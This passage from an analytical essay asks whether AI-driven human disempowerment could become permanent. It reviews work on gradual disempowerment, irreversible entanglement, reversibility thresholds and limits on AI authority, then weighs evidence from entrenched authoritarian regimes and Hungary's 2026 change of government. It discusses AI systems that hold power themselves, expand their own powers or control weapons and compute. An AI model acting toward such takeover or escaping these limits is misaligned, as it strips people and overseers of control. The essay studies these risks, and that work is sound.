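As partial evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison supports the claim that states become less accountable when they depend less on their citizens, but it doesn't show that this is inevitable. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Rights that people already hold may survive the loss of the economic conditions that helped produce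 them, at least while people still staff the police, the courts and the army.

Gradual disempowerment could become permanent if AI takes over the jobs of soldiers and other security forces. A government can't mistreat the groups from which it recruits its soldiers too badly, because soldiers may refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. Automated forces would weaken this check, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grow. Until then, a population that has lost economic and cultural influence can still rise up as a last resort. Rulers could remove that option through a coup with AI forces or through a long series of ordinary purchasing decisions.

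Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the different parts of society will reliably correct one another. If the economy stops serving people, voters can have the state redistribute its profits, but they argue that this shifts the burden instead of removing it. Citizens who used to fund the state would now live on payments from it, so the state would have economic leverage over them. They add that influence can flow in harmful directions too, and cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape public policy and public attitudes.

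The tobacco case also shows the limits of this reply. Many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's wealth. Doctors, judges, voters and officials could still act against it, and most of them had no stake in its profits. The strongest part of the case for gradual disempowerment is that AI could weaken all of these groups in the same period, for the same reasons. In the four-route illustration, this would mean the routes close at about the same time. But the argument doesn't show how completely they would close, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely recovery would be at any stage.

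The loss of control might be hard to notice. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of what happens, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. During the relative stage, incomes could rise, crime could fall and elections could still take place, so people would have little reason to resist when resistance was easiest.

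### Where the point of no return might lie

Three works from 2025 and 2026 address when the process would become irreversible. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the danger is that the process becomes harder to stop as it continues. As companies hand more work to AI, business becomes too fast and complex for people to follow, so they need still more AI to keep up. Eventually, society can't remove AI from its markets and infrastructure without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over. They call this "irreversible entanglement" and compare it to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense damage.

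Entanglement could deter owners from switching AI systems off even if they still held the off switch, because the disruption would be too great. But reversal doesn't require switching everything off at once. A country could withdraw AI from one sector at a time, or keep the systems running and change who gives them instructions, just as a power grid can change owners without being shut down. Entanglement closes these slower routes only if people have also lost control of the systems' instructions or the ability to retrain.

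*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, focuses on that ability. Sahoo proposes a *reversibility threshold*, the level of human capacity below which normal institutions can no longer rebuild it. In Sahoo's model, an institution's capacity to contest AI decisions shrinks each year by up to 8% through delegation and by a further 9% if people don't exercise it. An institution that delegates everything loses 17% of its remaining capacity every year, and half of it in less than four years. At these rates, institutions in the model reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years. They take 40 to 50 years if erosion is slower, and 8 to 12 if it is faster.

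Sahoo treats the existence of a threshold in all three cases as a robust result, but it is largely built into the model. The equation has no term for hiring, training or relearning, so capacity can only fall or stay level. If delegation continues, capacity will eventually drop below any positive threshold. Showing that recovery fails would require a model that includes attempts at recovery and a reason why they are too weak.

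Sahoo's threshold is a useful idea, but it still hasn't been measured, and the historical check has problems as well. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, without recovering after the financial crisis, and also describes this as a fall from about 86% to about 52% of all federal spending. The dollar amounts and percentages can't both be right, since the government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. Even an accurate record of low spending would show only that Congress didn't raise it, not that it couldn't.

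*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, by Wesley Shu and Peng Wei, examines what would keep people above such a threshold. Shu and Wei would deny AI systems any authority over decisions that are very hard to undo, such as the use of force. They would also bar AI systems from directly controlling critical resources, including weapons, computing clusters and large capital accounts, and from expanding their own powers beyond a small amount without outside approval.

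Shu and Wei argue for such strict limits because AI systems will make so many decisions that even a low error rate offers poor protection. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, a million independent actions have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Shu and Wei also respond to the common reassurance that AI will always depend on human infrastructure. They write that financial networks also depend on people, yet produce outcomes that no individual meaningfully governs.

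Shu and Wei prove that if all three limits hold at all times, control stays with a human institution. The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, because the limits already reserve the decisive powers for humans. The hard part is making the limits last, and the paper explains well why they might not. Each exception to the limits saves time or money, staff who could do the work by hand leave, and the next exception looks smaller than the last.

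The limits restrict what AI may do without human approval, but they don't specify how many humans must approve. A dictator who personally authorised every action of a robot army would satisfy all three conditions. Control would remain with a human institution, as the theorem guarantees, but everyone else could be permanently disempowered.

### Objections to the route

Some objections give reasons to think people won't lose power in these ways. If those reasons are good, the risk is smaller, but they don't show how people could regain power if they lost it anyway.

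Finnveden and colleagues claim only that a near-permanent institution is *feasible*, and they allow that almost nobody may want to build one that its founders couldn't later change. But in *Weak point in "most important century"*, an essay on gaps in his own earlier argument, Karnofsky argues that an open society gets new chances to close itself every year, and closing once may be enough to make it permanent. A 0.1% chance each year adds up to 63% over a thousand years if the yearly chance stays the same. An open society could lower that chance by dividing power and making closure illegal, just as the ruler of a closed society can lower the chance that it reopens. A future of this kind, in which people deliberately preserve openness, is one of Karnofsky's three broad possibilities.

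One objection is that property would keep people from being powerless even after AI takes over most work. Retired people already live on savings and pensions without working. Similarly, people could own land, shares and other assets in an AI economy, and trade with AI systems for what they want. People as a group would be weaker than the AI systems, but each person is already weaker than the rest of society, and the law usually protects them.

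This is a serious reply to the claim that lost wages lead to poverty, but a weaker one to the claim that people would lose influence. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth at first and earn 5% a year on it, while AI systems, or the few firms that use them best, own the other 10% and earn 10% a year. After 50 years, people own 47% of the total, and after 100 years, 8%, even though they are more than 130 times richer than at the start. They could avoid this by holding shares in the fastest-growing firms, as long as those firms sell shares and honour shareholders' rights.

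Property also depends on enforcement. A retired person keeps her pension because courts order payment and the police will act on the order. If the dominant side controls the courts and the police, it decides whether her claims still count, so property can't be an independent way back. Property could help earlier, while the law still holds, because people who own the data centres and use their voting rights control one of the means of reversal.

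### Objections to control over reversal

Other objections bear directly on permanence because they deny that the dominant side would hold every means of reversal, or that it would always use them to keep others out of power.

Several rival AI systems might check one another. A post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued, in a related criticism of Karnofsky, that competition between societies would keep the world changing even if each government fully controlled its own society. Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might not do this. Whoever develops advanced AI first could gain the equivalent of a lead of several centuries in a few months, the major powers could agree to divide up space and leave one another alone, and settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. A reader commenting on Forethought's summary raised the same difficulty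 for MacAskill, asking whether AI institutions with conflicting values would keep evolving, as species do.

Continued competition could prevent any one side from ruling forever, but it might not help people. Power might pass from one AI system to another for thousands of years without returning to humans. In Karnofsky's account, unchecked competition could even lead predictably to most of the galaxy belonging to beings that do little except strive for resources. A rival has a reason to restore human influence only if people can help it win, or if it already cares about them. The objection from plurality is therefore strongest while people still have something to offer a rival, such as votes, skills or control of useful assets.

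Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to AI dominance today would face sabotage from its rivals, ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and that this threat could deter any state from seeking dominance. Such a standoff would make it harder for one side to remove every means of reversing human disempowerment worldwide. But they also argue that military competition forces governments to rely on AI, because an army without it would lose. Rivalry could therefore prevent any state from dominating the others while also making each state less able to do without AI.

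In common use, an "aligned" AI system does what its developer or owner wants. This weakens another objection, that if engineers solve alignment, people could ask for their power back and the AI systems would comply. Whether the systems complied would depend on who asked. Kulveit and colleagues stress that societies could drift away from human interests even while each system faithfully carries out its local task. For example, a tax ministry's AI might serve the ministry perfectly and still refuse a request from the taxpayers.

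A more careful version of the objection is that people would ask their AI advisers whether they were losing influence, and honest advisers would warn them. That would make a gradual, unnoticed loss less likely. But advisers who warn people might be unable to help them. The government might forbid AI systems from helping anyone who wants to weaken it, and a leader who acts on the warning may lose to one who ignores it.

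Alignment is a much stronger objection if the AI systems answer to the public. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution able to prevent every revolt could still let its population change the system by voting. Machines that enforced the result of a vote, regardless of who lost, would keep a way back open more reliably than any human army has. So secure control of force doesn't imply permanent disempowerment. Much depends on whose instructions the enforcers follow and who can change that.

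If the instructions come from one ruler, people can still hope that he changes his mind. MacAskill agrees that a global dictator might later give up power or rethink his values at length. But he warns that a dictator may well want to entrench his power, and he thinks long reflection is less likely under a dictatorship because nothing would force the dictator to hear opposing views. A long-lived ruler would make reversal even less likely. Suppose a new ruler takes over every 20 years, and each has a one in ten chance of being willing to open the system. Over ten successions, the chance of getting at least one such ruler is 65%. With a single ruler who never ages, there is a one in ten chance that he is willing at the start, and after that people have to wait for him to change his mind.

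The last objection is that no human institution has ever been that stable. Finnveden and colleagues reply by listing what brought past states down and asking whether each cause would still operate. Other countries defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Rebellions succeeded when soldiers joined them or stood aside, or when the rebels were strong enough to win anyway. Loyal AI forces would do neither, and with a large enough advantage in strength they would defeat the rebels. New technologies have often shifted power to new groups, but an already dominant institution could adopt them first or ban them.

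Death and old age also brought change, though perhaps less than expected. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer without ageing. This suggests that most dictators lost power for other reasons first. Ending ageing would therefore add little to a ruler's security unless AI also protected him from coups, revolts and invasions.

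This reply works well for the causes on the list, but the list can't be complete, as the paper acknowledges. The paper makes its most confident claim about an institution that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts total stagnation. For a society lasting trillions of years, it rates feasibility as more likely than not and gives 20% as a fairly robust minimum. Doubts about hidden flaws, drifting goals or unforeseen rivals are stronger over such long periods, because even a tiny yearly risk accumulates, and much weaker over a few centuries. With an exit rate of 0.1% a year, a closed state is almost certain to end within 10,000 years, yet it has a 74% chance of lasting 300. A near-absorbing state could therefore be possible even if every claim about millions of years is wrong, and it would take a different argument to show that people could escape one within their lifetimes.

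## How often entrenched incumbents have lost power

No country has lost power to AI systems, so nobody can count how often people win it back. The closest cases with a long record are governments that kept holding elections while bending the rules in their favour. Many also controlled the courts and much of the news, some for decades. If that much control made rule permanent, few of these governments would have fallen.

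Levitsky and Way (2020), in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, define a competitive authoritarian regime as one where meaningful democratic institutions exist alongside serious abuse by the incumbent, so that competition for office is "real but unfair". When they introduced the idea in 2002, they stressed that such regimes have four arenas in which an opposition can still challenge the ruler and sometimes remove him: elections, the legislature, the courts and the media. Incumbents usually have the further advantage of more money than their opponents.

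Incumbents use different methods to gain an advantage in elections, the legislature, the courts, the media and civil society. In Nicaragua, the authorities took away one party's legal status in 2008 and stripped the main opposition of its seats in the legislature in 2016. In Honduras, Juan Orlando Hernández packed the Supreme Court while he led Congress, and the court later set aside the constitutional ban on re-election for him. Elected governments elsewhere have used similar methods. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes a 2016 Polish law that let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public broadcasters, and Indian rules on foreign funding under which thousands of civil society groups lost their licences.

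### What happened to 35 regimes

Levitsky and Way identified 35 competitive authoritarian regimes in the early 1990s and followed them until 2019.

| Outcome by 2019 | Regimes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Became democratic | 15 | Mexico, Taiwan, Ghana |
| Became democratic, then relapsed | 6 | Serbia, Senegal, Mali |
| Became fully authoritarian | 4 | Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon, Russia |
| Stayed competitive authoritarian | 10 | Kenya, Madagascar, Zimbabwe |

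Of the 35 regimes, 21 gave way to democracy at least once in 29 years, and 14, or 40%, never did. If every regime had the same exit rate *p* in every year, then (1 − *p*)²⁹ = 0.4, which makes *p* about 3.1% and the average wait about 32 years. At that rate, about 96% of such regimes would end within a century, which is slow for the people living under them but far from permanent.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only 35 cases. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 2% to 4.6% a year, or an average wait of 22 to 51 years. The estimate also depends on the starting date. Some regimes joined the list as late as 1995, and counting every regime from that year raises the annual rate to 3.7%.

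The assumption of a constant rate is a more serious problem. Fragile regimes tend to fall first, so the ones that remain are probably harder to remove than the average suggests. The period was also unusual because, after the Soviet collapse, the United States and Europe had about fifteen years of unrivalled influence and used some of it to press for elections. Nearly every competitive authoritarian regime in East-Central Europe and the Americas had become democratic by 2004. Exits that depended on this pressure are weak evidence of how often incumbents would lose power without it.

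The estimate also depends on what counts as an exit. Madagascar is among the ten regimes that stayed as they were, yet two of its presidents lost power in that time, in 2002 and 2009, so 3% a year is too low as an estimate of how often people get rid of a ruler. For human disempowerment, it matters more whether a population regains lasting influence, and 3% is too high for that because six of the 21 regimes that became democratic had relapsed by 2019. Georgia, one of the other fifteen, has probably relapsed since, as *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) now classifies it as an autocracy.

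### Other ways of counting

*Party system institutionalization and the durability of competitive authoritarian regimes* (Kim, Bernhard and Hicken, 2024) covers a longer period and more countries. It tracks 111 regimes between 1945 and 2018, for a total of 940 years of rule. Democracy replaced 24 of them, and another authoritarian regime replaced 50. The sample includes only ruling parties that had won at least two elections in a row, so it leaves out parties that fell early, and new regimes may be replaced at higher rates than these figures suggest.

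*When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* (Hern and Jacob) covers 105 elections from 1995 to 2024 in which a leader or party sought re-election while democracy was eroding. The incumbent lost 22 of the 54 elections in countries that were still democracies (41%), but only 8 of the 51 in countries that were already autocracies (16%). The table converts these figures to yearly rates, assuming an election every five years.

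| What counts as an exit | Rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| First move to democracy (35 regimes, 1990–2019) | 3.1% | 32 years |
| Move to democracy (111 regimes, 1945–2018) | 2.6% | 39 years |
| Any fall of the regime (the same 111) | 7.9% | 13 years |
| Election defeat, country still a democracy | 9.9% | 10 years |
| Election defeat, country already an autocracy | 3.4% | 30 years |

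The first two rates are close, although they use different definitions and cover different periods. The last two are more relevant to the thesis about permanence, which predicts that exit rates fall as a ruler gains control over the means of reversal. The rate falls by about two-thirds between them, which supports the thesis. But part of that drop may have another cause, because incumbents who have turned a democracy into an autocracy are likely to be more popular or more ruthless than those who failed on the way.

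Hern and Jacob also found that incumbents lost more often after obvious repression, such as jailing opponents or closing newspapers, though mainly in democracies. Quieter measures, such as packing a court or changing the rules on media ownership, can do as much damage but give voters less to react to. Similarly, the dictator's allies in Svolik's model can't punish moves they don't notice.

The state of the opposition also mattered. In Kim and colleagues' data, a move to democracy was more likely when the ruling party lost seats while seats also shifted among opposition parties that already held some. The arrival of new parties had a less reliable effect, perhaps because most of them lacked the organisation to press an advantage. *Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone* (2026) makes a related argument from two upsets, Turkey's 2024 local elections and Hungary's 2026 national election,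 in which a single credible party won after broad opposition coalitions had failed.

### Pressure from abroad and weakness at home

Levitsky and Way explain the different fates of these regimes partly by *linkage*, a country's ties to the West, and *leverage*, its dependence on the West. Where both were strong, rulers who stole elections risked losing trade, aid and their supporters' foreign connections. After the government of the Dominican Republic stole the 1994 election, powerful people broke with it. In Honduras, Hernández won re-election in a vote marred by irregularities, but the US government stayed silent, and business leaders and officers saw little reason to desert him.

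Rulers can also find other patrons. Subsidised oil and an estimated $4.5 billion in aid from Venezuela helped Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega, withstand Western pressure. As China and Russia offered more support to such governments and Western interest in promoting democracy declined, Western pressure became less likely in many countries at once to remove entrenched rulers.

Within a country, whether incumbents keep power depends mainly on the strength of the state and of the ruling party. In Kyrgyzstan in 2010, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police and drove President Kurmanbek Bakiyev from power. Madagascar's Didier Ratsiraka fell in 2002 because the army would not act against crowds protesting a stolen election. His successor left office in 2009 after army units mutinied.

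A ruler with a weak party is more vulnerable to resistance from his own allies. In late 2018, after a Russian naval attack, Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, declared martial law in terms that would have postponed the coming presidential election. Opposition from his allies helped force him to amend the declaration. The election went ahead on schedule, and he lost heavily.

Levitsky and Way use the term *pluralism by default* for politics that stays competitive because the ruler lacks the means to suppress competition. It helps explain why 21 of the 32 competitive authoritarian regimes they counted in 2019 were in Africa, the region with the weakest states. But it gives a population little security. The state weakness that lets protesters remove a bad government also makes a good one easy to overthrow, and that weakness lasts only until a ruler finds the money or the tools to build a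 stronger state.

### The regimes that hardened

Belarus and Russia were once competitive authoritarian regimes, like Mexico and Ghana, but became fully authoritarian. Venezuela went from democracy to competitive authoritarianism under Hugo Chávez, and then to full authoritarianism. All three kept holding elections, but their incumbents no longer risked losing office through them. V-Dem, a research project that rates democracy around the world, still counts Russia among 57 "electoral autocracies", according to the analysis site Re: Russia.

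In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko's government jailed or barred his strongest rivals before the 2020 election, and the security forces suppressed the mass protests that followed. Russian officials kept Alexei Navalny off the presidential ballot in 2018, and he died in prison in 2024. In Venezuela's 2024 election, the authorities barred the leading opposition figure, María Corina Machado, and declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing results by polling station. Cambodia's Hun Sen banned the main opposition party and jailed or exiled its leaders.

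The regimes that later lost power had biased courts, friendly media and more money than their opponents too, so these advantages can't be what sets the hardened regimes apart. The hardened regimes also closed two routes to removal that had stayed open elsewhere. They kept serious challengers off the ballot or denied them a fair count, and their police and army reliably suppressed people who objected. That reliability makes it safer to ban a popular candidate, which is dangerous for a ruler whose soldiers may refuse to act against protesters.

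This contrast is partly circular, however. Researchers call a regime fully authoritarian because it has shut out its opponents, so finding that such regimes shut out their opponents proves nothing. The useful test is whether they then last longer, and there are too few cases for a firm answer. None of the four regimes in the table that hardened had become democratic by 2019. But even with an annual exit rate of 3%, sixty years of rule, combined across several regimes, would pass without an exit about 16% of the time.

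Hardening can also reverse. Levitsky and Way list Guinea, Kyrgyzstan and Uganda as countries that moved from near-total control back to competitive authoritarianism. Maduro eventually lost power when United States forces captured him in January 2026, and his vice-president took over. Full control at home had not protected him from foreign intervention, and his removal didn't by itself return power to Venezuelans.

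### Reversals and relapses

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) has a much larger sample. It combines the judgements of thousands of country experts into yearly scores, including an index of electoral democracy from 0 to 1. *Autocratization* is a substantial and sustained fall on that index. Marina Nord, a researcher at the V-Dem Institute, counts 198 such episodes between 1900 and 2023. Of these, 102 (52%) ended in a "U-turn" back towards democracy.

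*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024), which uses data to 2022, counts a democratic recovery as a reversal only if it begins within five years of the end of the decline, so that it can plausibly be a reaction to it. The paper found 44 reversals that had started in democracies. In 39 of these, democracy had broken down completely before it recovered, so even a complete breakdown can be reversed.

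Reversal seems to become much less likely the longer a decline lasts. *U-turns*, a January 2025 policy brief from the V-Dem Institute, reports that successful reversals came on average within four to six years of the start of the decline, or roughly one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that had broken down returned to its earlier level if the decline had lasted more than a decade. The brief calls reversal after that point "close to impossible". Hungary, where voters removed a government in 2026 after sixteen years in power, is an early test of this rule.

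If the rule holds, it is consistent with a ruler lowering the exit rate year by year. But part of the pattern comes from how a reversal is defined. Ghana had a coup in 1981 and began to democratize in 1992, but Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues don't count this as a reversal because a new regime had become established in the meantime. Levitsky and Way count Ghana among their fifteen democracies. A country can therefore fail to recover quickly and still become democratic a decade or two later.

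The 52% figure also includes recoveries that never reached democracy. Bianchi and colleagues examined the 68 U-turns up to 2022 that brought a country back to roughly its earlier level, and found that 36 began and ended with undemocratic governments. Thailand is a current example. It has improved since the end of military rule, but in 2024 its Constitutional Court dissolved the party that had won the previous year's election.

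Their main objection is that recoveries no longer last. They report that nearly 90% of the countries that returned to democracy after an authoritarian episode since 1994 failed to keep the restored level for five years. That percentage is based on only 19 cases, 2 of them successes, and the counts in the article don't quite agree. The article also gives a total of 21 cases, five of which ended too recently to judge. Excluding those five would leave 16 cases and a failure rate of 88%, which still supports the conclusion.

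The test is strict. A country fails if its score drops by more than 0.05 within five years, and a solid democracy's score could drop that much while the country remained a democracy. But the two countries that passed, Mali and Malawi, both became undemocratic in the sixth year.

Bianchi and colleagues give several reasons for relapse. One is that winning office doesn't return the other means of reversal. After Poland's Law and Justice party lost in 2023, its appointees on the Constitutional Tribunal and an allied president obstructed the new government's reforms. The government could follow the rules and wait, or break them and weaken the rule of law it had promised to restore. Another reason is that the winners may like the powers they inherit. In *How Oppositions Turn Authoritarian*, Choi and Shen-Bayh (2025) studied more than 40 African elections since 1990 in which an opposition candidate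 beat an incumbent who had been eroding democracy. In half of these cases, democracy then stagnated or declined. They argue that opposition leaders learn which repressive tools work from years of facing them.

Zambia fits this account. Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had imprisoned, won the presidency in 2021 and promised reform, but by 2025 V-Dem again classified the country as an autocracy. Sri Lanka shows that a successful reversal can follow a failed one. Bianchi and colleagues use its failed reforms after 2015 to illustrate how hard recovery is. Since those reforms, protests have driven out the ruling family, voters have elected a president from outside the traditional parties, and Nord and colleagues report the highest democracy score in the country's history.

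The optimists and their critics therefore disagree less about permanence than about what follows an exit. Frequent relapse is evidence that democracy is unstable in these countries, but not that authoritarian rule is permanent. Relapse still affects how much influence people have over time. If authoritarian rule has a 3% chance of ending each year and democracy has a 2% chance, a country will spend about 40% of its time under authoritarian rule in the long run. If democracy's chance of ending is 6% instead, that share rises to two-thirds, even though no loss of power is permanent.

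### Rulers who still needed people

Nearly all of the domestic exits described here involved people whose cooperation the ruler needed. Voters chose someone else and officials counted the votes, or soldiers stayed in their barracks, or a president's own allies refused to postpone an election. The estimated exit rate of about 3% applies to rulers who had considerable control over the rules, the courts and the news but only partial control over the people who carried out their orders.

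This is fairly strong evidence against one version of the thesis, because control over the rules of contest, even combined with considerable control over information, has not usually made a loss of power permanent. The record is much weaker evidence about rulers with automated enforcement. Bakiyev lost power in Kyrgyzstan because his police were too few and too poorly equipped, and a government that could buy capable security machines would not have that problem. AI could make weak states as capable of repression as strong ones, and so end "pluralism by default", in which politics stays open because the state is too weak to close it.

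Replacing voters is harder. Levitsky and Way point out that people in most of the world see multiparty elections as the only legitimate way to gain office, and that no rival model has the appeal communism or fascism once had. A ruler who wants that legitimacy has to hold elections and accept some risk of losing, however many machines he commands. But he may want it less once he no longer needs it to keep officials and soldiers loyal, and AI systems that held power themselves might not want it at all.

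Another reason for caution is that much of the pressure for reversal in the 1990s cases came from foreign governments, which the local ruler didn't control. Such governments would still exist if AI entrenched one ruler in one country, but a side that dominated the whole world would face no foreign pressure. None of the regimes in these datasets ever had that kind of dominance.

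## Hungary, 2010 to 2026: an entrenched government removed and its rules undone

Unlike averages over dozens of regimes, a single case can show which means of reversal worked in a particular country and what became of the old rules afterwards. Hungary is a useful case because its government had changed nearly every rule by which a rival could replace it and still lost. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed from 2010 until the spring of 2026, when it lost to Tisza, a new party whose leader, Péter Magyar, had broken with Fidesz two years earlier.

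### Rules that only two-thirds could change

Two-thirds of the members of Hungary's single-chamber parliament can change the constitution. Fidesz won that many seats in 2010 and used them to write a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, and to put subjects such as elections and the courts under laws that also need a two-thirds vote to change. A later government with 55% of the seats could pass a budget but not change the electoral system.

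Fidesz also redrew the electoral districts and changed how votes turn into seats. Of the 199 members, 106 represent districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 93 come from national party lists. Under an unusual rule that Hungarians call winner's compensation, the votes a winning candidate didn't need go to her party's national list. If she wins a district by 25,000 votes to 18,000, she needed only 18,001, and the other 6,999 help her party win list seats. The party that is ahead in the districts therefore gains twice. *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* (Kelemen, 2026) explains that Orbán was betting his opponents would stay divided, so that Fidesz would always be the largest party.

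Loyal appointees held posts with terms that would outlast an election defeat. In June 2025, ten months before it lost power, the Fidesz majority elected a chief prosecutor, Gábor Bálint Nagy, for nine years. It had chosen the president, Tamás Sulyok, in 2024 for a five-year term. Fidesz had earlier cut another official's term short. The new constitution that took effect in 2012 ended, years early, the mandate of András Baka, the head of the Supreme Court and a critic of the government's judicial reforms.

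### The election of 12 April 2026

Tisza won easily, and Orbán conceded defeat the same night. Sadurski (2026) points out in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* that the result was almost a mirror image of the previous election.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Fidesz | Tisza |
| Turnout | 69.6% | 79% |
| Winner's share of votes | 54% | 54% |
| Winner's share of seats | 67.8% | 70% |
| Runner-up's share of votes | 37% | 38% |
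| Runner-up's share of seats | 28% | 26% |

Changing the constitution requires two-thirds of the 199 seats, or 133. In a strictly proportional system, Tisza's 54% of the vote would have given it about 107 seats, enough to govern but 26 short of that threshold. Tisza got the other seats it needed from the bonus Fidesz had designed for itself.

Only a dominant opposition party could win that bonus. Magyar set out to lead one, and smaller parties stood aside to avoid splitting the vote. The Europe Center's *Hungary's 2026 Election Signals Democratic Shift* (2026) summarises an account by the political scientist Hanna Folsz, who stresses that Tisza held rallies in places of every size, including the rural areas where Fidesz was strongest. The party talked about the economy and corruption and mostly avoided subjects that would divide its voters.

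### What Fidesz had closed, tilted and left open

Fidesz had filled the courts and supposedly independent bodies with its own people, so opponents who alleged corruption or abuse of power had little prospect of a remedy. It had also prevented opponents from undoing its rules through ordinary legislation, because changing them required a two-thirds majority and no plausible opposition majority would be that large.

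The Fidesz government tilted elections in its favour by spending state resources on the party's campaigns and by controlling public broadcasting and, through friendly businesses, much of the private press. But independent outlets survived, many of them by persuading readers to pay. According to Végh, in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, they were credible enough that whistleblowers in the police and the army brought them allegations of abuse. A documentary released shortly before the vote showed how local bosses bribed and intimidated poor rural voters. Volunteers then went to the affected villages on election day to watch the polling and deter further bribery and intimidation.

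Fidesz let its strongest rival stand and campaign across the country. There was some manipulation on election day, but it was limited, and officials counted the votes accurately enough to register the government's defeat. The government never turned to open violence against its opponents, although Végh reports some surveillance and intimidation. Orbán had not hardened his regime as Lukashenko had in Belarus.

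Money from the European Union is harder to classify. Hungary received more of it per person than any other member state, and Orbán used it to reward the businesspeople and officials who kept his system going. For about a decade he was also protected abroad, because Fidesz belonged to the same European alliance of parties as Germany's Christian Democrats and Chancellor Angela Merkel blocked serious sanctions. Fidesz left the alliance in 2021, Merkel left office, and in 2022 the EU began to suspend funds, about €32 billion in all. The suspension became possible because politicians outside Hungary changed their minds or retired, which nobody in Hungary had brought about.

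Kelemen thinks this pressure was crucial, because the lost funds slowed the economy and voters who had tolerated corruption stopped doing so when their living standards fell. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German newspaper, drew the opposite conclusion, that Hungarian democracy had worked without any lecturing from Brussels. One election can't settle the matter, since inflation was also high and Orbán had been in office for sixteen years. But the suspension clearly took away money that Fidesz had used to keep its allies loyal, and Magyar could promise to get it back.

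According to Végh, Fidesz didn't close the remaining routes because large-scale fraud or violence would have put foreign investment and Orbán's claim to rule at risk. Hungary's open economy depends on that investment, and Orbán's claim rested on winning elections. He did move toward closing them near the end, when he set up a Sovereignty Protection Office that resembled Russian measures against critics, but it failed to stop Tisza.

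### The same majority, used in reverse

The new government began by amending the constitution. In June 2026 parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past service, which rules out Orbán, who has served twenty years. The limit will also apply to Magyar (Bayer, 2026, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*).

The next target was President Sulyok, who could delay laws by vetoing them or sending them to the Constitutional Court. He refused to resign, and on 11 June he asked the court whether parliament could end an official's term by constitutional amendment. Seven of the fifteen judges withdrew, citing conflicts of interest. The court dropped the matter because it needs ten judges to decide such a case, Daily News Hungary reports.

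New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026) reports that parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz and its ally stayed away in protest. One clause ended the president's term on the day after the amendment took effect. Another set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which forced out the court's president, Péter Polt, an Orbán ally. The amendment also limited members of parliament to twelve years.

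Sulyok had five days to sign the amendment ending his own term. If he had refused, the government would have started impeachment proceedings, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's president signs constitutional amendment ending his own mandate*. He signed on 18 July, under protest. Insight Hungary's *Sulyok signs law ending his term in office* (2026) reports that Nagy, the chief prosecutor, resigned the same month after repeated calls from Magyar to go, with eight years left to serve. On 11 August parliament elected András Baka, whom Fidesz had pushed out of the Supreme Court, as president. He was the only candidate and received 140 votes, according to Xinhua's *Andras Baka elected as Hungary's new president* (2026).

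### Whether this repeats the method

Orbán predictably called the July amendment tyranny. Human Rights Watch called the law "reminiscent of the Fidesz era" (quoted in Shelton, 2026, *Hungary's president signs amendment ending his own term*), and its criticism is harder to dismiss because it had often criticised Orbán too. Sadurski describes Magyar's approach as fighting fire with fire and leaves open whether it will be good for Hungarian democracy.

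Sulyok argued that the constitution already had a procedure for removing a president, which required proof of a deliberate breach of the law, and that the majority had bypassed it because he might use his powers against them. The president's office added in a submission (Sándor Palace, 2026) that European institutions had criticised much about Hungary under Orbán but never the rules for electing or removing a president.

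People with no sympathy for Fidesz criticized the procedure. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) says that the public had five days to comment on the July draft, although the law requires at least eight, and no chance to comment on the June amendment. ConstitutionNet's *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* accepts that Sulyok had failed in his role badly enough to justify removal, but objects that the government removed him in one sentence and gave almost no reasons.

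The legal scholar Nóra Chronowski defends the removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). She calls it extraordinary but justified as a temporary step towards a new constitution. The new president serves only until that constitution takes effect, or for five years at most, and nothing barred Sulyok from standing again. She also doubts that he acted on principle. In 2025 he signed, without comment, a Fidesz amendment that let a minister suspend the citizenship of some dual nationals.

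Chronowski also cites as precedent the clauses that Fidesz itself wrote into the constitution to end the terms of Baka and the data protection commissioner. This is the weakest part of her defence because, as she reports, European courts ruled against Hungary over both dismissals. The precedents show that Fidesz used the method, not that it was lawful. In the end she relies on a difference of purpose, which may be real, but a future government could also claim a good purpose. Sereg (2026) reports in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* that the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, is due to take up the removal on 11–12 December 2026.

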